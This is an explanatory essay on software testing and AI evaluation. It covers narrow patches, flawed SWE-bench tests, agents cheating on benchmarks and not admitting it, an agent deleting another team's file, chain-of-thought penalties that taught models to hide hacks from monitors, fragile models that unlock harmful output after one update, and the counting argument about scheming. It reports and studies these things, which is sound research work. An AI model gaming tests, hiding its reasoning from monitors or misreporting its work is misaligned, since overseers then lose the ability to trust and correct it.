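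Refinement did use the tests to guide revisions. When a patch failed, a model received the test and the error messages and revised the patch or the test, up to 15 times. For Claude, this produced 22 more patches that passed, but 14 of them (64%) failed the hidden tests, about three times the rate for the original patches. The comparison is not entirely fair, because refinement was used only on tasks where the first attempt had failed, and those were probably harder.

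One bug report was about inconsistent single and double quotation marks. The refined patch called a text-replacement function three times, which was just enough to pass the test. Other patches accessed private parts of a program to pass a test, which created a security risk.

Ahmed and Shinnar also tried refining patches without showing the model the test. Fewer patches then passed, but between 57% and 72% of the newly passing ones still failed the hidden tests. These percentages are rough because each comes from fewer than 20 patches. Even when the model was told only that its patch had not passed, repeated attempts could produce one that passed the test without completing the task.

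On average, though, using tests still improved the patches. With Claude, refinement solved a net four more tasks. This is progress, since Smith and colleagues had found that repair often made nearly correct programs worse. But the visible tests suggested 22 successes, far more than the four real ones.

### When the hidden tests are wrong

Ahmed and Shinnar's tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects that OpenAI released in 2024. A model receives a description of each problem and the code from before developers fixed it, and has to write a solution that passes tests the model never sees. AI companies widely used the benchmark to track their models' progress at programming.

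In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of the problems (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too strict about how to write the solution. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original developers chose but the problem description never mentioned. Solutions that used any other name would fail even if they worked. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

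These tests reject correct programs, which is the opposite of the error made by GenProg's exit-code tests, which accepted wrong ones. A score can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it, and some of the patches that Ahmed and Shinnar counted as failures may have been correct.

The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had reached 80.9%. OpenAI did not audit the problems that o3 usually solved, so there could be more flawed ones.

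Some models had information that the problem descriptions left out, because their training data included the projects' public code and discussions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One problem's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which its description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that a parameter of this name had been added around version 4.1 of the software. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks.

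The two faults reinforced each other, because a test that requires an unstated name is nearly impossible to pass without having memorized the answer. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting scores on it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Cheating

GenProg had no way to look for the answers to its tests. AI agents often do, because they can search the web, read files and run commands on the computer where the test runs. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. By this definition, a narrow patch could count as reward hacking even if the model was trying to solve the problem. Cheating is more deliberate. An agent that opens a file of answers has taken a step that makes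 sense only as a way to get credit without doing the task.

| | What happens | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow solution | The program works on the tests but not on other inputs | The patch that returns 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8 | Too high |
| Cheating | The agent gets around the task | Finding a published solution online | Too high |
| Faulty test | The oracle gives the wrong verdict | Requiring the name `get_annotation`, or checking only the exit code | Too low or too high |

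Each problem needs a different remedy. New tests can reveal a narrow solution, but an agent that can find the answers to the old tests may find the answers to the new ones too. If a test rejects correct work, better solutions and more honest agents won't help.

Cheating can account for a large part of a score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time. In the other passes, they cheated by methods such as looking up published solutions or reading the flag from the files used to run the test. Some models' scores were as much as five times too high.

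Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more often. The methods also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own software. Ignorance of the rules therefore explains only some of the cheating. In similar tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked.

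More recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's safety tests launched in December 2026, includes the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers commonly train agents with rewards for completing tasks, yet some of these agents almost never cheated in these scenarios, so training on scores does not inevitably produce frequent cheating.

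*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan's rates also include cases where an agent crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. This is bad behaviour, but it differs from fooling a scorer. We also cannot infer from 25 scenarios, even with five repeats of each variant, how often a model would cheat across everything people use it for. The rates could also be misleading if models recognize that they are being tested.

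How often an agent cheats also depends on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Agents that had seen a successful cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem. A model may therefore cheat much more often in a team than it does alone.

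Efroni notes that people and language models are both unreliable judges of whether an agent has cheated, and so builds known loopholes into programming tasks. A program can then detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count for those loopholes but misses any others an agent might use.

### How held-out tests wear out

Held-out tests can catch narrow solutions, because a patch that works only by exploiting gaps in one test suite will probably fail on another with different gaps. But they become less effective at this as developers use the results to choose or improve a model.

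This can happen quickly. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and anyone can submit answers and see only their score. Someone who knows nothing about the subject submits random answers and, if they score below 50%, reverses them all, which turns 49% into 51%. Answers chosen this way score about 51.3% on average.

Suppose a person answers a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random, sees only the total score, and reverses every answer if the score is below 50%. After doing this 1,000 times, the person answers each question by a majority vote of all the sets. The vote scores about 79% on the test, while the best single set would score about 55%. The vote does better because each score gives a little information about the hidden answers, and the vote combines it. On new questions, the method would still get only about 50%. Blum and Hardt described an attack of this kind on machine-learning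 competitions in *The Ladder* (2015).

Researchers therefore had good reason to worry about benchmarks that thousands of people had used for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked two of them, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which test whether models can identify the objects in pictures. They collected new test images, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them.

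Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and those with higher scores on the old images had an even larger lead on the new ones. This suggests that overfitting did not cause the drop. If years of reuse had mainly taught researchers to exploit the old test images, later gains should have shrunk or vanished on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder and that reuse had done little damage.

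One explanation is that researchers trained their models on separate images and used the test mostly to compare them, unlike the person with the random answers. The models also tended to make the same mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) proved in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that this similarity reduces overfitting, because testing many similar models reveals less about the test set than testing many unrelated ones.

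This is good evidence that choosing between models by their scores on a shared test can be fairly harmless. It is less reassuring about SWE-bench Verified, where the answers had entered the training data, because training on a test's answers can fit a model to them far more closely than choosing between finished models can. It is also less reassuring about reinforcement learning, where a program's test results can become the reward for thousands of rounds of training. Ahmed and Shinnar mention earlier work in which this kind of training led a model to disable tests instead of repairing the code.

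Test designers have responded partly by keeping tests private. Gray Swan does this to keep its test items out of training data. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended the public part of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs that models had seen the answers. It also called for more tests that experts write privately. Such tests are expensive, and keeping them secret makes it harder for outsiders to find the ones that reject correct work.

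## Equal scores from different internal algorithms

GenProg's two patches for the median program had equal scores, but better tests could distinguish them because their outputs differ on some inputs. If two models produce the same outputs on every input by different means, no test of outputs can distinguish them. Many arguments about AI safety start from this limit, but it is far from enough to support some of their conclusions.

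### From the score to the algorithm

Score-only training ranks a model with weights θ by a loss such as

L(θ) = the average, over the training examples, of loss(f_θ(x), y),

where f_θ(x) is the model's output for input x and y is the right answer. The argument about internal algorithms is short:

1. The loss depends on the model only through its outputs on the training data.
2. Different internal algorithms can produce those outputs.
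3. Therefore, the loss cannot favour one of these algorithms over another.

This is valid, but it doesn't show that training is as likely to produce one of these algorithms as another. A loss only ranks models, while gradient descent starts from particular weights and moves in particular steps, so it could reach one algorithm far more often than another even if both have exactly the same loss.

### Models that differ on untested inputs

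In the maze example from Hubinger and colleagues, where every door in training is red, rewarding the agent for reaching anything red would give the same scores as rewarding it for reaching a door. The two objectives lead to different behavior in mazes that have blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. A trained agent that goes to the blue doors has an objective that agrees with the training objective beyond the training data, which Hubinger and colleagues call robust alignment. One that goes to the red objects is only "pseudo-aligned". This second agent may still be excellent at getting through mazes, so its abilities carry over to the new mazes while its objective does not.

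A comment on Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) describes a similar result from a real experiment. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin to random positions in only a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. More varied data can therefore remove this kind of ambiguity, if developers think of the right variation.

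Testers can also vary the situation to learn why a model misbehaves. *Why do models task game* (2026) found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed its tasks depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. A crude habit would not depend on these beliefs. But this method only works where the possible motives lead to different behaviour. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, doubted that current incidents come from models with coherent long-term plans, but said that a model with a real long-term objective could in principle behave exactly like one that is just gaming a test.

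### Models that agree on every input

Two sorting programs can produce the same output for every list and still work differently. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the results. For a million numbers in reverse order, insertion sort makes about 500 billion comparisons, while merge sort needs at most about 20 million. Both programs get the same score if it counts only correct outputs.

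Neural networks that learned modular addition are a less obvious example. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 8 + 7 = 3 on a twelve-hour dial. Small transformers trained on it often represent each number as a point on a circle. If two numbers are at angles α and β, their sum is at α + β, and a network can compute the sum in more than one way.

- **The clock method** multiplies the coordinates of the points, using identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.
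- **The pizza method** averages the two points. The midpoint lies in the direction (α + β)/2 or exactly opposite, and doubling either angle gives α + β. The midpoint of 2 and 4, for instance, is in the direction of 3, which doubles to 6.

The pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial, such as 4 and 10, because their midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. Networks handle these pairs by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

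Zhong, Liu and colleagues described both methods in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) and found that small changes to a network's design or starting weights could determine which one it learned from the same data. However, McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that such networks all carry out one abstract algorithm, in which several circles each narrow down the answer and together identify it. Whether two networks use different algorithms therefore depends on how detailed the description is. Insertion sort and merge sort, for example, follow different steps, but both sort by comparison. The second premise of the argument holds for detailed descriptions, but anyone drawing conclusions about danger has to show that models can differ at a level relevant to danger.

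For safety, the most urgent differences are in how models behave on untested inputs, because people constantly give language models inputs that were not in the training data. If two models agree on every possible input and nobody changes either of them, one cannot give a harmful output that the other would not. Their internal differences would still matter to anyone trying to prove something about a model or monitor its internal activity. Belrose and Pope go further and write in a footnote that a change in an AI's goals would have no practical consequences if it did not alter the AI's behaviour in any scenario. This may be true of a model that stays the same, but developers keep training models after testing them, and further training could make two models that behaved identically behave differently.

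### Identical outputs, different updates

Suppose two small networks each take two inputs, p and q, where p is the strength of an ordinary request and q is the strength of a forbidden one. Each network's output should depend only on p.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | h₁ = p | h₁ = p + 5q |
| Second hidden unit | h₂ = q | h₂ = 5q |
| Output | h₁ | h₁ − h₂ |
| Output in terms of p and q | p | p |

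The networks give the same output for every input, so every test of their outputs gives the same result. We can then train each network for one step on a harmless example, p = 1 and q = 0, where the right answer is 2, using squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1.

| Output after one step | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request (p = 1, q = 0) | 1.44 | 1.64 |
| Forbidden request (p = 0, q = 1) | 0 | 1 |

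Network B now responds to the forbidden request, which was not in the training example. Before the update, q reached the output by two routes that cancelled exactly. The update raised the output weight on h₁ from 1 to 1.2 but left the weight on h₂ unchanged, because h₂ was zero on the training example. The routes no longer cancel, so the output for the forbidden request is 1.2 × 5 − 5 = 1. If the network had used 50 instead of 5, the output would have been 10.

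The first premise of the argument is still true, since both networks had the same loss. But gradient descent uses the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and those slopes depend on how the network is arranged inside.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. They call a model statically aligned if it produces no input-output pair from a forbidden set, such as a request for bomb-making instructions paired with a reply that provides them. The model is robustly aligned for a given set of new training data if it still produces no forbidden pair after one gradient step of any size on that data. They showed that, under mild conditions, a model can be statically aligned without being robustly aligned, for any forbidden set and any new data.

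Their proof takes two successive layers of a network, with weights W₁ and W₂, and replaces them with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹, where A is any matrix that has an inverse. The replacement changes no output, because

W₂A⁻¹ × AW₁ = W₂W₁.

It does change the slopes, and Bakman and colleagues show how to choose A so that one update produces a forbidden output. Network B comes from network A in this way. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden outputs hidden this way can grow in proportion to the number of spare hidden units.

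This limit is stricter than the one Dijkstra described for the multiplier. Trying all 2⁵⁴ multiplications would have taken too long, but it would have settled whether the circuit was correct. Even testing a learned model on every input would not show how it will behave after its next update.

To see whether language models could have this weakness, Bakman and colleagues built some that did, using a training loss with two parts. One part rewarded good behaviour with the current weights, and the other rewarded bad behaviour after a single update on 32 harmless instructions. The results below are for Llama-3.2-3B before and after that update.

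| | Original model | Deliberately fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to harmful instructions | 97.5% → 97.3% | 95.4% → 8.5% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 58.8% → 58.2% | 54.9% → 6.2% |
| Score for revealing "forgotten" facts | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

The trivia score fell because the update made the model answer dishonestly, for example by claiming to come from another planet. A different sample of the same kind of instructions also triggered the failures. An update on mathematics problems hardly triggered them, and 92.3% of replies to harmful instructions were still safe after it. The method stopped working when the step size was ten times smaller.

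The experiments show that testers can learn very little from good test results about a model that someone later fine-tunes. They also count against the idea that training can respond only to outputs, since one update had very different effects on models with similar scores. A model's internal arrangement affects where gradient descent goes next, but this does not mean that gradient descent favours the arrangements people want.

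The original models barely changed, and Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces such extreme fragility. Their fragile language models also weren't exactly equivalent to the originals, so a thorough enough test might have revealed a difference. The researchers reply that the builder of a fragile model could train it to behave well on any fixed benchmark. This is a good reply for public benchmarks, but it would be harder to train a model to behave well on tests the builder has never seen.

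### What narrows the outcome

The loss only partly determines which model training produces. Many developers add a penalty for large weights, often proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 3 for network A and 53 for network B, so the penalty favours A, even though the two networks produce identical outputs.

The architecture and the starting weights also affect which algorithm a model learns, as they did with the clock and pizza methods. Developers usually set the starting weights at random, which makes some functions much more likely than others before training begins. In a reply to critics, Belrose argues that this initial distribution over functions gives the relevant sense of "simplicity" for neural networks.

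We can also expect simple functions to be common because they leave more of a model's bits free to vary. Suppose a model consists of 100 bits, and one rule takes 20 bits to specify while another takes 60. If the remaining bits can take any value, 2⁸⁰ settings implement the first rule and 2⁴⁰ implement the second. A random setting is then about a trillion times as likely to implement the simpler rule. Many different settings of a real network's weights also compute the same function, although real networks are not lists of instructions with spare space at the end.

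Experiments show that something strongly favours functions that generalize. Belrose and Pope describe a network that Caballero and colleagues trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. The number of functions that fit those 992 answers has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions get nearly every other sum wrong. The network still learned to solve problems it had not seen.

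Tom Goldstein and colleagues tested whether networks are unable to represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. They added a term to the loss that rewarded an image classifier for doing badly on images outside the training set. They found parameter settings with near-perfect training accuracy but less than 53% accuracy on test images, where guessing would get 50%. Many of these settings were close to the one that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5% on the test images. Networks can therefore represent the bad functions, and ordinary training avoids them even though they score nearly as well on the training set.

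Training's bias towards simplicity is the best reason to think that algorithms with equal scores aren't equally likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the favoured algorithm is the intended one. In the maze, "red" may well be easier for a network to compute than "door", because doors come in many shapes and can be seen from many angles. In the video game, going right was simpler than finding the coin. The bias helps when the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the data, but it can do harm when a simpler rule fits equally well.

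### Counting misaligned goals

Joe Carlsmith's counting argument, from the report *Scheming AIs*, is the best-known attempt to use equal scores to make a prediction about dangerous AI. A schemer here is a model that behaves well in training to gain power later. Carlsmith reasons that a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to get a high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all such goals would give it a reason to behave well during training. In this sense there are "more" schemers that score well, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to select one.

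Belrose and Pope reply with a parody in which the same reasoning leads to the prediction that training will select a network that overfits. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalize, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs, so there are "more" networks that overfit. The addition network is a clear counterexample to this prediction. They conclude that arguments of this form are unsound, and they put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

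The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them, but the resulting probabilities depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on which possibilities are treated as equally likely.

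| How to choose the chord | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Pick both endpoints at random | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| Pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle | 1/4 |

All three methods seem fair, and the question has no answer until someone specifies how to choose the chord. Similarly, "a random goal" has no definite meaning unless someone describes the process that produces goals.

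Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that a "hazy" version of the argument was more convincing. In this version, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still get a high reward, so the possibility of scheming deserves serious weight unless there is some reason to think that training will avoid it. Belrose and Pope answer that there also seem to be lots of ways for a model to overfit.

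In the discussion of their essay, Evan Hubinger and others tried to repair the argument by counting programs, or settings of the weights, instead of functions. Simple functions then count for more, so the argument correctly predicts that networks generalize. It could still favour misaligned goals if these are simpler to specify than the intended one. Belrose denied that program length is the right measure for neural networks. Another commenter asked what the counting added once functions were weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times out of 1,000, there are countless wrong guesses about its bias, but it would be a mistake to conclude that any guess is almost certainly far off.

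A short calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Compare two hypotheses about a trained model, that it is a schemer and that it is not:

odds after seeing the score = odds before × (chance of this score if it is a schemer ÷ chance of this score if it is not).

If both kinds of model would score equally well, the fraction is 1, and the score does not change the odds. For overfitting, the fraction can be tiny. A network that guesses at random among the 19,999 possible sums has about one chance in 10⁴³ of getting ten new problems right, so ten right answers are overwhelming evidence against that kind of overfitting. But a capable schemer would pass the same held-out tests as an honest model.

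The success of deep learning therefore refutes the parody's conclusion but does not directly test Carlsmith's. It seriously weakens the strict argument by showing that counting functions is a bad way to predict what training will do. It does not show that the probability of scheming is below 0.1%, and to support a number that low, Belrose and Pope need positive evidence about what training favours. They mention, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. This is relevant, but language models already learn to respond very differently when a single word, such as "not", changes the meaning of a request.

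One critic of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argued that almost any reasonable way of distributing probability over goals would give friendly ones a tiny share. The author replied that, among DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction might produce one with legs, yet evolution produces legs easily because it selects for them. The author accepts that counting can provide some evidence, but thinks it should carry less weight the further it is from how developers train models.

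Research on the training process would be more useful than either side's intuitions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a given trait more common. Such measurements could eventually replace some of the guesses about prior odds.

### The comparison with science

Philosophers of science call a similar problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory. Every observation so far fits both the theory that gravity always works and the theory that it will stop working in 2030. Scientists prefer the simpler theory, and this has worked well. Waiting until 2030 would show which theory is right, just as a blue door would show what the agent in the maze is pursuing.

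Some theories predict all the same observations. In Newton's physics, no experiment can show whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed in a straight line. Many philosophers conclude that there is no real difference between these two descriptions. Belrose and Pope take a similar view of goals, which they regard as a way of describing patterns in behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. If nearly all the small black dots around the frog are flies, natural selection favours snapping at dots as much as snapping at flies. Fodor thought this was a serious problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think it is a mistake to assume that the frog must have one precise inner goal.

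They also argue that an objective represented inside a system may be a poor guide to what the system does. For example, a hospital planning system might ask a language model for many possible plans and pick the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which staff constantly clean the operating room and never perform the surgery. It would exploit the classifier's errors and would not necessarily be good at avoiding lawsuits. Hubinger and colleagues allow for such gaps by distinguishing the objective a model uses internally from its "behavioural objective", the one an ideal observer would infer from what it does.

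This helps with models that agree on every input, where a dispute about the "true" goal may be empty. It helps much less with the maze, because an agent that goes to red objects behaves differently from one that goes to doors, whatever we call their goals. The developers would like to know which one they have before anyone uses it.

AI developers have an advantage over physicists because they can change the data and the training procedure, and can examine the weights, although interpreting them is difficult. Their disadvantage is that a model with evaluation awareness might behave differently when someone is testing it, while gravity does not.

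### Scoring the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If equal answers can come from different algorithms, a natural suggestion is to score the reasoning too. Google accidentally did something like this in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, as *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

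| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of hacks rose in line with the suspicious features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, though someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training was working well. In a comparable run where the scorer no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The penalty did not necessarily cause the rise in hacking, since training that rewards completed tasks can increase hacking on its own. This was a single small run that was not part of any production model.

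We would expect this result from the argument about equal scores. Once a score depends on a model's reasoning, that reasoning is another output. The penalty falls only on a model that describes its shortcut. A model that takes no shortcut and a model that takes one without mentioning it both avoid the penalty, and the second scores higher if its shortcut completes a task that the first fails.

Scoring a model's reasoning sometimes helps. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning could catch far more cheating than one with access to only its actions and outputs. When OpenAI made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, a small amount of training produced agents that were more capable and better behaved. But with more training, agents learned to hide their intentions while they continued to cheat.

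Other companies have accidentally exposed models' reasoning to scoring during training. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, this happened in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected two earlier models. It also happened at OpenAI, which investigated and found no sign that the reasoning had become worse at revealing misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with that analysis, so the effect Google measured is not inevitable.

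Ordinary software testing could catch many of these errors. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the scorer receives. A sample of that size would miss an error that affects 8% of episodes only about once in 4,000 tries, but it would almost always miss an earlier error at Anthropic, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000. For rarer errors, Redwood Research proposes an automated, large-scale test that involves changing only the reasoning and checking whether the reward changes.

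Training may make a model's reasoning less revealing even if the scorer never sees that reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports toy experiments that penalized models for mentioning in their final answers that they had cheated. The models also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning, although the penalty applied only to the final answers.

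## Measuring how much a test can detect

Engineers can test a test suite by planting small faults in a program, running the suite, and counting how many of the faults it catches. Similarly, AI researchers now train a known fault into a model and see whether an evaluation finds it. The results help people interpret a passing score, provided the planted faults resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

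### Mutation testing

This short program correctly reports the larger of any two integers:

```
if x > y then m := x
else m := y
```

A mutant is a copy of the program with one small change. Here are the results of running six mutants on the tests (3, 5), (5, 3) and (4, 4).

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| `x > y` becomes `x < y` | Caught, because (3, 5) gives 3 |
| `m := x` becomes `m := y` | Caught, because (5, 3) gives 3 |
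| `m := y` becomes `m := x` | Caught, because (3, 5) gives 3 |
| `x > y` becomes `x > y + 1` | Missed |
| `x > y` becomes `abs(x) > abs(y)`, which ignores minus signs | Missed |
| `x > y` becomes `x ≥ y` | Missed |

No test could catch the last mutant, because it differs from the original only in how it handles ties. Zhu and colleagues give the usual formula for the mutation score, which leaves out such equivalent mutants:

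score = D / (M − E),

where D is the number of mutants caught, M is the total number and E is the number of equivalent ones. Here the score is 3/(6 − 1), or 60%. The two other missed mutants show what the suite lacks, which is numbers that differ by one and numbers below zero. Adding the single test (−3, −4) catches both, because each of them reports −4, and the score rises to 100%.

The original three tests already ran every line of the program, so line coverage alone would have shown nothing to improve. Mutation testing also exposes weak oracles. For example, the libtiff test scripts that checked only for exit code 0 would miss any mutant that changed the output but still exited with 0.

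Mutation testing has two main drawbacks. The number of possible mutants grows roughly with the square of a program's length, and no algorithm can always determine whether a mutant is equivalent to the original. In experiments that Zhu and colleagues cite, an average of 8.8% of mutants were equivalent, and people had to identify them.

An older technique, error seeding, uses planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose someone plants 20 faults, and testers who don't know where they are find 15 of them along with 30 real faults. If the testers also found three-quarters of the real faults, there were 40 real faults and 10 remain. But planted faults are generally much easier to find than real ones. If the testers found real faults at only half the rate they found planted ones, there were 80 real faults and 50 remain.

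### What mutation testing assumes

Catching mutants is useful only if it indicates how well a test catches the faults programmers really make. The competent programmer hypothesis and the coupling effect together provide this connection. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, formulate the hypothesis as saying that a program is either correct or close to a correct one. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, describe the coupling effect as the tendency of tests that uncover simple errors to uncover much more complex ones too.

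Budd and Angluin made the role of nearby programs precise in 1982 by defining local correctness, and Zhu and colleagues give the definition. Let F be a set of alternative programs that includes the program p. The program p is locally correct relative to F if every program in F either computes the same function as p or gives a wrong output on at least one input.

A locally correct program can still be wrong, because every program in F might be faulty. But if F contains a correct program, p must be correct too. That program never gives a wrong output, so by the definition it computes the same function as p.

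A similar argument applies to tests. A test set is adequate relative to F if, for every program in F that computes a different function from p, at least one test input makes the two give different outputs. Suppose that F contains a correct program and that p passes an adequate test set, judged by a correct oracle. Then p is correct, because if it computed a different function from the correct program, it would have failed at least one test.

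The faulty program described earlier, which began by setting m to zero, can be repaired with one small change, starting with m := x instead. The faulty and repaired versions differ only when both numbers are negative, so any test set that is adequate relative to a set of programs containing the repaired version must include such a pair, and the faulty program would fail on it.

Bergadano and Gunetti, in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, use this definition to connect testing with learning. Their method uses a learning procedure to find an alternative program that fits all the tests so far, then looks for an input on which that program and p differ and adds it as a new test. The process ends when only p and its equivalents fit the tests. A learner could then identify p's function from the tests alone. In the maze where every door is red, the training data are inadequate in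 this sense, because both "seek doors" and "seek red things" fit them.

The coupling effect can be proved for some simple kinds of program. Budd and colleagues studied decision tables, in which each rule specifies the actions to take for some combination of yes-or-no conditions and can mark a condition as irrelevant. If every rule leads to a different set of actions, and a few other assumptions hold, then tests that catch every change of a single "irrelevant" entry to "yes" or "no" will also catch every other wrong table with the same conditions and actions. A table with 20 conditions and 30 rules has at most 1,200 such changes, so 1,200 tests are enough, whereas testing every possible input would take about a million.

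The proof fails if different rules can lead to the same actions. Budd and colleagues give an example with two tables, each with four conditions. The tables agree on eight tests that catch every mutant of one table, but they disagree on at least one other input.

The best evidence for everyday software is empirical. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers at Google had fixed. For each bug, they generated mutants of the affected code and looked for any that the existing tests missed but the tests added with the fix caught. They found at least one such mutant for 1,043 of the bugs, about 70%. A developer who had seen that mutant earlier might have written a test that also exposed the bug, but the study could not show that this would have happened.

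The researchers examined 50 of the remaining 459 bugs by hand. Stronger or additional kinds of mutation might have helped with 27 of them, but the researchers could think of no suitable kind for the other 23. Some of these were subtle configuration mistakes, and others were in higher-level specifications. Petrović and colleagues concluded that mutation testing helps to check whether programmers have implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the correct algorithm.

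### Do the assumptions hold for networks?

Neither assumption carries over directly to neural networks. Gradient descent keeps changes that improve a score, so a trained model may be "close to correct" in the sense that most of its outputs are acceptable. But the competent programmer hypothesis assumes that a small edit would make the program correct. Nobody knows whether a small change to a language model's weights would make it meet its specification, and for most uses nobody has written a complete specification.

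It is also unclear what the counterpart of a mutant would be in a learned model. Changing one weight at random is easy, but a hidden objective would probably depend on many weights, so researchers usually train a whole behaviour into the model instead.

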